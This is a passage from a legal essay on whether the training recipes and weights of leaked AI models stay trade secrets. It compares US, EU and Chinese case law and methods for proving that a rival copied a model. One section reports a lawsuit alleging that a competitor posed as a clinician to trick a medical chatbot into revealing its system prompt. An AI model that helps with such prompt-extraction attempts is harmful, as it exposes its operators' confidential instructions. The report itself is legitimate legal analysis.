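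A rival who knowingly downloads a stolen model would struggle to show lawful possession. The rival could more plausibly argue that the model is available to the public, since the article does not specify who must have made it available. However, the directive's recitals describe lawful reverse engineering as the study of a lawfully acquired product. Article 4(2) also makes it unlawful to copy, without authorisation, files under the owner's control from which someone can deduce the secret. This clearly covers an intruder who copies a weight file from the developer's server, but a downloader could argue that the copy on a public website was no longer under the developer's control.

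Article 1 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) lets member states protect trade secrets more strongly than the directive requires, but only if they respect Article 3. If a leaked file counts as available to the public, Article 3 makes studying it a lawful way to acquire a trade secret throughout the Union, and member states cannot prohibit this by passing stricter laws.

Under Article 4(4), a person who receives a secret from someone else acts unlawfully if they knew, or ought to have known, that it came directly or indirectly from a person who was using or disclosing it unlawfully. This is close to the American test.

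Article 4(5) also covers *infringing goods*, which EU Monitor defines as goods whose design, characteristics, functioning, production process or marketing "significantly benefits" from a trade secret that someone unlawfully acquired, used or disclosed. A company that makes, sells or imports such goods is liable if it knew or ought to have known of the unlawful use, even if it never learned the secret itself.

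Suppose a rival unlawfully extracts a data mixture from a leaked model and trains a new model on it. A reseller who knows this could be liable for selling the new model if that model benefits significantly from the mixture. Copying one common training setting would probably not be enough. The directive does not define "goods", so it is also unclear whether the term covers a model that customers use only over the internet.

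### Two views of secrecy after a leak

In the American definition of a trade secret, the words "through proper means" qualify "readily ascertainable" but not "generally known". These last two phrases support different views of what happens after a leak.

On one view, only lawful ways of learning a fact count. If nobody can discover a developer's data mixture without analysing a stolen file, nobody can ascertain it by proper means, so it remains a secret. The number of layers would also qualify for protection if no lawful copy existed and the developer had never disclosed it, even though software can read that number from a leaked file in seconds. AvidAir supports this view, because the workshop could not excuse itself by showing that it might have reverse-engineered the figures.

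On the other view, information that has become generally known is no longer secret, no matter who was at fault. The developer can still sue the person who released it, but cannot stop everyone else from using it. The California Court of Appeal took this view in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner*. Proskauer's *People v. Laiwala, 115 Cal. App. 4th 850* (2004) cites the case on information that was already widely known. The association controlled the encryption on DVDs. A program that defeated the encryption appeared online in 1999, and the association said its author had reverse-engineered a DVD player in breach of the software licence. By the time the association asked for an injunction, hundreds of websites carried the program. The judges refused to stop one of the people who had republished it, but added that putting a secret online does not end its protection if few interested people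 see it.

The two views conflict less than they seem to, because a fact can be hidden in a widely available file without being generally known. Thousands of people may have a leaked model without any of them knowing its data mixture. The weights would then no longer be secret, because everyone with the file has them. The mixture would stay secret until someone worked it out and told enough people in the field, unless the law counted an easy analysis of the stolen file as a proper way to find it.

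European law protects the developer less when facts are easy to read from the file, because its definition of a trade secret does not require ready access to be by proper means. A court could find that a layer count in a freely downloadable file is readily accessible to every AI engineer.

### The leaker, the rival and the reader

| Person | If only lawful ways of learning count | If general knowledge ends secrecy |
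|---|---|---|
| The leaker | Liable | Liable for the original leak, but perhaps not for later use of the weights |
| A rival who downloads the file knowing its origin | Liable for taking the weights, and probably for secrets worked out from them | Not liable for weights that have already spread, but still at risk over other secrets |
| A researcher who reads the inferred facts in a published paper | At risk if the paper shows that they came from a leaked file | Not liable once the facts are generally known |

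An employee who breaks a confidentiality agreement and an intruder who copies a server both use improper means. The weights were secret when they took them, so they are liable under either view. It is harder to decide whether they also acquired the training recipe, because a person can copy a file and post it online without learning anything about the data mixture.

One way to prove a rival liable is to show that its knowledge came through someone who had improperly acquired the secret. The rival could argue that the leaker never had the data mixture, only a file from which a skilled analyst could estimate it. The European directive largely defeats this argument because it covers files from which someone can deduce a secret. An American developer would have to argue that taking the file meant taking whatever it contained, or that analysing a file one knows to be stolen is improper. The second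 argument is available because the statute uses the word "includes" to introduce its list of improper methods, so the list need not be complete.

The developer probably has the stronger argument in this dispute. Someone who knowingly buys a stolen, locked safe can hardly claim the contents by being the first to open it. The comparison works less well for a statistical estimate. An analyst who estimates that code made up 20% of the training data, give or take five percentage points, has not found the exact mixture in the file, and the developer would have to show that the estimate was accurate enough to reveal the secret.

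A claim can also fail over what the defendant knew. In June 2026 Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of obtaining secrets from former xAI employees. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), asking a new employee about past work is not the same as encouraging theft. A developer would similarly need facts connecting a rival company to the leaked file, not just a vague suspicion that one of the rival's engineers had studied a copy.

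A researcher who reads a paper based on a leaked model is in the safest position. If the paper does not reveal that source, the reader may have no reason to know it. If it does, the reader could be at risk at first, but publication may soon make the findings generally known. The Federal Circuit's implant decision suggests that published findings can become generally known even if nobody has used them.

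The paper's author is more exposed to legal claims than its readers, because the author discloses the information while it is still secret. Article 5 of the European directive requires courts to reject claims against people who disclose a secret in exercising their freedom of expression, so an academic author might have a defence under it. A company that published a rival's recipe to weaken the rival's lead would find that defence harder to use.

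### Eating the pie without learning the recipe

The rival may only want to run the leaked model. In *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel*, a California appeals court considered whether running a program uses the trade secrets in its source code.

Silvaco makes software for designing electronic circuits. According to Proskauer's *Cypress Semiconductor Corp. v. Superior Court, 163 Cal. App. 4th 575 (2008)*, a former Silvaco employee put some of its secrets into DynaSpice, a competing program from Circuit Systems, in late 1998. Silvaco sued, and the case ended in 2003 with a settlement and an agreed judgment. Silvaco then pursued companies that had bought DynaSpice, including Cypress Semiconductor, which it told by letter in September 2003 to stop using the program. Such a letter makes it much harder for a customer to deny having reason to know that a program contains someone else's secrets.

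Intel, another customer, had only the machine code of DynaSpice, and Silvaco admitted that nobody could discover the source code from it. Sunstein's *Overzealous Trade Secret Plaintiff Gets His Just Desserts* describes how the judges compared source code to a secret pie recipe. A baker who steals the recipe may be liable, but a customer who eats the pie is not, because eating it doesn't reveal the recipe. The California Court of Appeal therefore ruled for Intel in *Silvaco Data Sys. v. Intel Corp* (2010).

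By this reasoning, someone who runs a leaked model does not use its training recipe, because generating an answer does not require the recipe. The same is true of a rival that fine-tunes the leaked weights with its own data and methods.

Running the model does use the weights, though, and if those are still secret, the developer may claim them as a separate secret. Silvaco had no similar claim to the DynaSpice machine code, which Circuit Systems sold openly. The decision therefore protects the user of a leaked model only against claims over the recipe.

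Silvaco admitted that Intel could not have worked back to the source code, which also limits how far the decision applies to leaked models. An analyst with a leaked model can recover parts of its training recipe. Someone who uses Barbero and colleagues' method to make a model reproduce its post-training examples is doing more than using the finished product. Those examples may be the developer's secret data, and training a new model on them would be a use of that data.

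European law treats customers much as the California judges did but is stricter with sellers. Article 4(5) covers making, selling, importing, exporting and storing infringing goods, but does not mention using them. A company that knowingly resold DynaSpice in Europe could have been liable without seeing Silvaco's source code.

### Questioning a model to learn its secrets

Most legal writing on reverse-engineering AI concerns closed services, which outsiders can study only by querying them. In 2023, Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, asked a panel of trade-secret lawyers whether anyone could reverse-engineer ChatGPT, and several laughed. Hrdy's *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* (2025) explains that partial reverse engineering was clearly possible by early 2025. OpenAI had just accused DeepSeek of distilling its models.

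Hrdy expects courts to draw on the cases that let software companies keep their source code secret. But a secret that someone can learn by asking a few clever questions may be readily ascertainable. A court would then have to decide whether the questioning was more like taking apart a product bought in a shop or breaking into a computer.

Hrdy thinks standard terms of use that every user has to accept are unlikely to create a duty of confidentiality, even if they form a valid contract. But they might still make questioning the model improper. Some courts have held that knowingly breaking a website's terms to get information is improper by definition. In *Compulife v. Newman*, the Eleventh Circuit also treated using an automated program to collect insurance quotes from a public website as potentially improper.

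Someone who downloads a leaked model from a stranger has usually accepted no terms from its developer, so the developer has no contract to enforce against them. But if a thief or a disloyal employee released the file, the developer does not need a contract to show that something improper happened.

The analyst's tools may also matter. Hrdy, Joseph Avery and Mike Schuster found evidence of an "anti-AI bias", which Hrdy discusses in Written Description's *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025). Judges and jurors appear more likely to find misappropriation if the defendant used AI to obtain the information, which could count against a rival who trains a neural network to read a leaked model's weights.

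Hrdy's main example was OpenEvidence's February 2025 suit against a competitor, Pathway Medical. OpenEvidence runs a medical chatbot and claimed that its *system prompt*, the written instructions a model receives before each conversation, was a trade secret. Users normally cannot see these instructions. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used a false medical identification number to get unlimited access, then tried to trick the chatbot into revealing the instructions, which OpenEvidence called a *prompt injection* attack.

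Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argued that OpenEvidence's complaint described only an attempt to get the prompt behind OpenEvidence's chatbot, made in one 15-minute chat. According to Pathway, the chatbot kept answering that the questions were outside its scope. Pathway argued that a failed attempt is not misappropriation, because the civil statute requires someone to acquire, use or disclose a secret. It also objected that OpenEvidence had not said what was special about its prompt, when some companies, including Anthropic, publish theirs. If Pathway was right about attempts, a rival who tried and failed to work out a leaked model's data mixture would not have misappropriated the mixture, though the rival might still be liable for the weights.

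The litigation ended without a ruling on whether extracting a model's secrets through conversation is lawful reverse engineering. Doximity, which OpenEvidence was also suing, bought Pathway. In October 2025 OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway case but kept the right to sue again, as Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports. It planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity but later abandoned its trade-secret claim there too, according to 何 (2026), in *醫療 AI 數據竊取疑雲落幕 OpenEvidence、Doximity 訴訟和解*. In January 2026 a judge let its other claims continue, including computer fraud and breach of contract, and the companies settled in October 2026. OpenEvidence's choice to continue with the computer fraud and contract claims suggests those looked safer, but a developer could rarely bring either against a stranger who had only downloaded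 a leaked file.

### Models that developers release themselves

The law is much simpler if the developer published the weights. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss from OpenAI's official page has a lawful copy of a product made available to the public, which satisfies both the American exception and Article 3(1)(b). OpenAI released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which does not prohibit reverse engineering. Reading the width of its experts or estimating its training settings is therefore lawful.

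Other licences may be stricter. The European recitals allow a contract to restrict reverse engineering, unless another law limits such contracts. In the United States, a person who broke a restriction like this could be sued for breach of contract and, in some courts, could face an argument that the breach made reverse engineering an improper means of learning the secret. A licence for one model does not cover another. The researcher who used gpt-oss to study GPT-5 could examine the open weights freely, but had to follow OpenAI's terms of service when querying the closed model.

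A lawful release can also end protection for facts that someone else obtained unlawfully. Suppose an intruder had copied gpt-oss from OpenAI's servers in July 2025 and sold its unpublished dimensions to a rival. The rival could have been liable for using them that month, if it knew where they came from. After OpenAI released the model in August, any competitor could read those dimensions from the official files, so they were no longer secret. The release did not expose the filters and training code that OpenAI withheld.

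## Proving that a successor's secrets survived the leak

A developer that sues over a successor model (Model 2) has to separate what the older, leaked model (Model 1) revealed from what it did not. It must also show that the remaining information still has value, and that the rival used it or acquired it unlawfully. The leading American decisions on these points come from ordinary commercial disputes, but several recent Chinese cases concern AI systems.

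### Naming the secret

In July 2026 the Eighth Circuit ruled against Wilbur-Ellis, an agricultural company that had never clearly identified the secrets it was suing over. Four of its employees had resigned in August 2021 and joined a competitor, and the company sued them within days. It also wanted documents from the competitor, but the magistrate judge first ordered it to identify its secrets "with specificity", according to ArentFox Schiff's *Eighth Circuit Holds That Broad Trade Secret Categories and Unconnected Circumstantial Evidence*. Wilbur-Ellis produced six pages of broad categories, such as documents about its strategy and its customers. The judge thought these apparently covered everything the employees had come across at work, and refused to let the company search the competitor's files.

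The same vagueness later ended the trade-secret claims. Wilbur-Ellis had cited about 6,000 documents without specifying which contained secrets or who had taken them, so the trial judge granted summary judgment, which ends a claim without a trial if the evidence could not support it. The appeal judges agreed, and thought much of the claimed information looked "public or unprotected", according to *Eighth Circuit Affirms That Inadequate Trade-Secret Identification Can Foreclose Discovery and Claims* (Faegre Drinker, 2026). In January 2026 the Federal Circuit had upheld summary judgment against a business analytics company for a similar failure, as *Federal Circuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reports.

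A developer that claimed "our data, methods and weights" after a leak would make the same mistake, and some of what it claimed would already be on the internet. It could not rely on Posner's point in Rockwell that an owner does not forfeit real secrets by claiming too much, because Rockwell had at least identified particular drawings. The developer would need to list what an engineer can read from Model 1's file and what published papers contain, then identify specific records that neither covers. One such record might be the table giving each source's share of Model 2's training text in each phase.

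The Ninth Circuit, which includes California, gives owners more time to specify their secrets. Quintara Biosciences had sued Ruifeng Biztech under the federal statute, but the trial judge borrowed a California rule that requires an owner to identify its secrets with "reasonable particularity" before discovery, when the two sides exchange evidence. The judge struck out all but two of Quintara's claimed secrets, and Quintara lost at trial, as Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Refuses to Apply California's Reasonable Particularity Requirement* recounts. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit reversed the order striking them out. It held that the California rule does not control a federal claim, and that judges should usually wait until summary judgment or trial to decide whether an owner has been specific enough, according to Faegre Drinker's *Federal Appellate Courts Continue to Require That Trade Secrets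 Be Defined*.

The two appeal courts disagree less than they seem to. The Eighth Circuit did not require early identification in every case, and the Ninth Circuit let trial judges decide when owners disclose their secrets, according to Skadden's *9th Circuit Ruling Offers Guidance on Timing of Trade Secrets Disclosures* (2025). A developer suing in California may be able to examine the rival's evidence before committing to a final list of secrets. But a list of broad categories is unlikely to survive summary judgment in either circuit.

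Committing early to a list of claimed secrets is risky for the owner. A list that is too general includes things that are not secret, but one that is too specific may miss what the defendant took. Ciresi Conlin's *Recent Developments in Trade Secret Identification Litigation* calls this a catch-22. To reduce the risk, *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* (吴 and 郑, 2026) advises AI companies to define each item separately, with its own evidence, and then also claim the combination. After a leak, a developer that did this could lose its claim to the architecture and still have a claim to the data mixture.

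The rival will probably try to find each piece of the combination in a published paper. China's Supreme People's Court rejected that approach in a case about purifying an enzyme from human white blood cells. According to the court's summary, translated in China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, the general technique was known, but the owner had needed repeated experiments to settle the steps, their order and the quantities. The court held that separate documents that each disclosed one detail could not show that the public knew the whole process.

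A court in Shenzhen took a similar view of a recommendation algorithm built entirely from public models. It protected the owner's choice of which models to use and how to weight them, which the owner had made after testing ten thousand or more algorithms. The Federal Circuit's implant decision refused to protect a combination, but the missing piece in that case was a stitch that any competent surgeon would have picked. A developer that kept records of the trials behind its data mixture could use them to show that its choice was not obvious. 吴 and 郑 advise companies to save such records before any dispute begins.

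### Old information and failed experiments

Information that is still secret can lose trade-secret protection if it no longer has economic value. The Eighth Circuit held in Fox Sports Net North v. Minnesota Twins Partnership (2003) that obsolete information cannot support a trade-secret claim for this reason.

Old information isn't always obsolete, as Posner said of the drawings for discontinued printing presses. The best evidence that an old training method still has value may be that the developer still uses it. If the developer reused Model 1's web-page filter for Model 2, the filter is still useful. But if the developer replaced Model 1's data mixture because the new one did much better in tests, the rival can cite those tests to argue that the old mixture is obsolete.

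At the pace of progress Ho and colleagues estimate, a complete recipe could lose most of its value before a lawsuit ended. But their estimate describes whole recipes, and one good component might stay valuable much longer. The developer should also be able to claim for a period when the information was valuable, even if it is now obsolete.

Failed approaches can count as trade secrets too. The official comment to the Uniform Trade Secrets Act gives the example of long and costly research showing that a process does not work, because a competitor who knew the result could save money by not trying it. If Steerling-8B's developers had kept their failed trials private, a rival that learned the results from a former employee could have skipped those trials.

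A leaked model reveals almost nothing about its developer's failed experiments, so the leak does little harm to their secrecy. Proving that a rival used knowledge of those failures is much harder, because a company that avoids a dead end with stolen information produces the same model as one that guessed right the first time. A court also could not sensibly order engineers to run experiments they know will fail.

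### Tracing a rival's model to its source

Kinship tests can settle some disputes about weights if the court orders the rival to hand over its model's weights. Suppose the developer trained Model 2 from new random weights. If the rival's weights match Model 2's, the rival almost certainly had a copy of Model 2, because nobody could produce that match from Model 1, public papers or independent work. If they match only Model 1's, the rival built on the leaked model.

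If the rival's weights match neither model's, the rival started from its own random weights. It could still have used Model 2's secret recipe, because two models trained with the same recipe can have weights that show no detectable resemblance. A developer that suspects a rival of using its data mixture needs evidence beyond a comparison of weights.

American courts want that evidence to concern a particular secret. Wilbur-Ellis showed that its former employees had left together, downloaded files and reset devices. It also had a password-protected database. The Eighth Circuit found this insufficient because nothing connected those acts to an identified secret. Similarly, a developer could not win just by showing that three of its engineers had joined a rival that soon released a better model. A message in the rival's files containing Model 2's mixture table would be much stronger evidence.

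In 2025 the Supreme People's Court of China accepted less direct evidence in a case about a trained vision model, reversing a Shanghai court's dismissal of the claim (King & Wood Mallesons, 2026). The owner had developed a product that recognises a fingertip on a page and reads out the word beside it. It claimed its training code and a database of nearly a million labelled images as trade secrets. Its chief technology officer left and founded a competitor, and three of the project's engineers followed. Less than two months after its founding, the competitor had helped a partner demonstrate a tablet with the same function, which the owner had needed 17 months to develop.

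The owner could not inspect the competitor's code, so it tested both products on the same material. Zhao and Jiang (2026), in *Trade Secrets 2026*, report that the products performed almost identically and shared patterns of error. These results, together with the short development time and the engineers' earlier access to the secrets, were enough to shift the burden of proof to the competitor.

The competitor replied that it had built its product from open-source code, and that the product recognised fingernails, not fingertips. The judges did not believe that the competitor could have built it from open-source code in two months without plenty of training data. In one test, the product still worked when the nail was hidden. The court ordered the defendants to stop using the secrets, destroy materials containing them and pay 500,000 yuan, half what the owner had asked for.

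After a leak, this kind of evidence would be less convincing. A rival might have worked quickly because it started from Model 1. Both companies' models might make the same mistakes because they learned from the same public data, or because the rival distilled Model 2 through its paid service. The developer would need to find errors that Model 2 makes and Model 1 does not, preferably ones it could trace to private training examples. However, a rival that attributes its speed to the leaked model admits using a file it may have had no right to use.

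### The Douyin comparison

Another Chinese case depended on a comparison of the two companies' models. In June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, launched an effect that turns a user's face into a cartoon in real time. Douyin had trained the underlying model on artists' drawings paired with data on real people. Fifty days later Yiruike, which ran the app B612, launched a very similar effect. Douyin sued, asking for more than 5 million yuan, and won in a Beijing trial court.

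The Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld the result in March 2025. It considered whether Yiruike could have had access to Douyin's model, how closely the two models' structure and parameters matched, and whether Yiruike had evidence that it had developed its own. According to China IP Law Update's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court*, the models were highly similar in architecture and in the data for their convolutional layers, which process images, and Yiruike offered no evidence of substantial differences. The judges concluded that Yiruike had very probably used Douyin's model directly.

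The court applied Article 2 of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law, a general clause on unfair business conduct, rather than trade-secret or copyright law. Douyin therefore didn't have to prove that its model was secret. That might have been difficult because, as 廖 (2026) points out in *论作为独立财产保护的人工智能模型参数*, the model ran on users' own phones. An expert in the case thought Yiruike might have extracted it from the app, and 廖 argues that trade-secret law would probably have treated this as permitted reverse engineering.

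廖 also criticises what the court counted as parameters. The court's list included the number of channels entering and leaving a layer, the size of its filters and whether it used added constants. Developers choose these settings before training, so they are part of the architecture, not the learned weights. Comparing such settings would provide little evidence about copying between language models, because separately trained ones, such as the small versions of the first Llama and Llama 2, can share an architecture.

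Matching settings are more suspicious when the design is unusual, and the Beijing judges also had other evidence. But the settings alone could not rule out that both models came from the same open-source model, as Yiruike claimed but did not prove. 廖 cites some technical commentators who suspected that Yiruike had distilled Douyin's model without copying its weights.

Comparing the learned weights would have been better evidence. 廖 doubts that this usually works, because someone who steals a model will often train it further. Zhu and colleagues' test still worked after long further training, which is more encouraging for owners.

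Article 2 may also give a developer a claim in China after its leaked weights have stopped being secret. The American trade-secret statutes provide no such claim. 吴 and 郑 describe a case in which the owner of Mandarin speech recordings had publicly disclosed how to download the 200 hours in dispute. The appeal court held that those recordings were no longer a trade secret, but still found a competitor liable for unfair competition for offering them for download without permission.

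A rival that did its own work can defend itself with training logs, dated data lists and records of failed runs. Chinese judges have examined this sort of evidence closely. Zhao and Jiang report that judges doubted one company's laboratory notebooks partly because the notebooks contained no corrections and recorded success at the first attempt. Another defendant claimed independent development but admitted destroying all its drawings.

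Withholding evidence may not help a litigant. According to the software company Meishe, TikTok's owner ByteDance refused to hand over its source code in a copyright and trade-secret dispute between the two companies. The law firm Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner reports that the court compared decompiled code instead and found copying.

### The length of the head start

A developer that proves its case may still be unable to keep the rival's model off the market permanently. Courts often limit the remedy to the *head start*, the time the rival saved by taking the secret instead of working it out lawfully. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act lets a judge end an injunction once the secret no longer exists, or extend it long enough to remove the advantage the rival gained.

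Suppose a rival would have needed nine months of experiments to find a data mixture as good as Model 2's. Using Model 2's mixture gives the rival a nine-month head start, even if it sells the resulting model for three years. The developer could ask for an injunction of about nine months, or for money to cover what the rival gained during that time.

The Federal Circuit ruled in ams-OSRAM v. Renesas (2025) that the relevant date is when someone could have reverse-engineered the information, not when the defendant did, as summarised in Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review 2025*. Better methods of analysing AI models could therefore shorten the period a remedy covers, even if the rival never used them. Current methods, such as the one from Luo and colleagues, are probably too rough to reveal an exact mixture.

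The leaked file could make the date harder to establish. A rival might argue that analysts could have worked out a secret from Model 1 within weeks of the leak. The developer would answer that only lawful reverse engineering should count, which again raises the unsettled question of what counts as improper means.

Courts also disagree about whether an owner can recover the development costs that a rival avoided. The Second Circuit rejected such an award in a case involving Syntel, but the Fifth Circuit later allowed one in a case against Tata Consultancy Services. If an AI developer spent $2 million on each of 20 trial runs to find Model 2's mixture, the avoided cost would be $40 million, even if the rival had earned almost nothing from its own model.

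The developer could not simply add the cost of training Model 2 to its damages. According to WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2026), the Fifth Circuit requires an owner to tie its damages to the specific secrets the defendant misappropriated. A rival that took only the mixture saved the cost of the trials but still had to pay for its own main training run.

### One leak and two possible successors

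Suppose a 4-bit copy of Model 1, a finished chat model in a format made for running it, spreads across the internet. The developer then trains Model 2 from new random weights, with the same architecture and tokenizer but a revised data mixture. It offers Model 2 only as a paid service.

| Claimed secret | Visible in the leaked file? | Cost of inferring it | Generally known? | Strength of the claim |
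|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1's rounded weights | Yes | None | Yes, once enough people have the file | Weak, except against the leaker and people who took the file early |
| Model 1's original weights | Only to within a rounding step | No known method recovers them | No | Secret, but the lost digits may have little value |
| Architecture | Mostly | Minutes for the dimensions, longer for some other choices | Mostly, if it follows published designs | Weak |
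| Tokenizer | Yes | None | Yes, after the leak if not before | Very weak |
| Post-training examples used for both models | No, but the model may reproduce some | Many generated samples, with no sure way to check them | Only those from public collections | Moderate for examples the developer wrote |
| Model 2's exact data mixture | No | A rough estimate is cheap, but exact shares may take costly trials | Only in broad outline | Strong |
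| Common training settings | No | Almost nothing, because a guess will often be right | Yes | Very weak |
| Results of failed trials | No | The cost of repeating them | Partly, from published comparisons | Strong on secrecy, but use is hard to prove |
| Model 2's weights | No | Even a full training run would produce different numbers | No | Very strong |

The leak does not reveal that Model 2 has the same architecture as Model 1, so the developer might claim that fact as a secret. The claim would be weak, because developers often keep a design that works and a competent rival would guess it. Model 2's data mixture and weights are a much better basis for a lawsuit.

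The next case differs only in that the developer makes Model 2 by training Model 1's original weights on another 3 trillion tokens, after the 15 trillion used for Model 1.

| | Model 2 starts from random weights | Model 2 continues from Model 1 |
|---|---|---|
| What the leaked file shows about Model 2's weights | Nothing, weight by weight | Their starting values, rounded |
| What it shows about Model 2's training text | Hints, if the developer reused data | Traces of the text used for the first five-sixths of training |
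| What a match between Model 2 and a rival's model proves | The rival had Model 2 | The rival had Model 1 or Model 2 |
| Training the rival could say it had left to do | All of it | About one-sixth |

The developer can still claim Model 2's weights as a secret, because nobody can use Model 1 alone to calculate what changed. But the developer now has to show that the change itself is valuable, as Rolls-Royce had to do for the new measurements in its revised repair document. Test scores for the two models would be the obvious evidence.

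The remedy could also shrink. The rival would argue that its head start was short because it could have trained the leaked Model 1 to the same standard with a sixth of the computing. The developer would reply that the rival had no right to start from Model 1.

The mixture for the last 3 trillion tokens remains hard to work out, even for a rival that knows a lot about Model 1. Suppose code made up 20% of Model 1's text and 50% of the added text. Its share of all 18 trillion tokens is then

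(0.20 × 15 + 0.50 × 3) / 18 = 25%

A rival that knew the 20% and the 25% exactly could calculate the 50%. But if it estimated the overall share at 27% instead of 25%, it would get 62% for the added text. Because the added text is only a sixth of the total, an error of two points in the overall share becomes an error of twelve points in the share for the added text.

Proof of use is what changes most. Any descendant of Model 1 will now appear related to Model 2, so an ordinary kinship test can't show which file the rival had. An expert could instead subtract Model 1's weights from both models and compare the two sets of changes:

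similarity = (rival's changes · Model 2's changes) / (size of rival's changes × size of Model 2's changes)

The result is 1 if the changes point in exactly the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. If the rival started from Model 2 and made unrelated changes half as large as the developer's, the result would be about 0.89. A rival that trained Model 1 on its own data should score much lower. The developer would have to establish how much lower, because two companies that train the same model on similar text may change it in similar ways.

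Rounding may provide another clue. Every weight in the leaked 4-bit file sits exactly on a rounding mark. Supervised fine-tuning can move a typical weight by only a tiny fraction of the gap between marks, so a rival's model fine-tuned from that file would still have weights clustered tightly around the marks. Model 2's weights would lack these clusters because the developer trained it from the unrounded Model 1. If a rival's model is related to Model 1 but has no such clusters, the rival may have obtained Model 2 or an unrounded copy of Model 1. Long enough training from the leaked file could also have erased the clusters.
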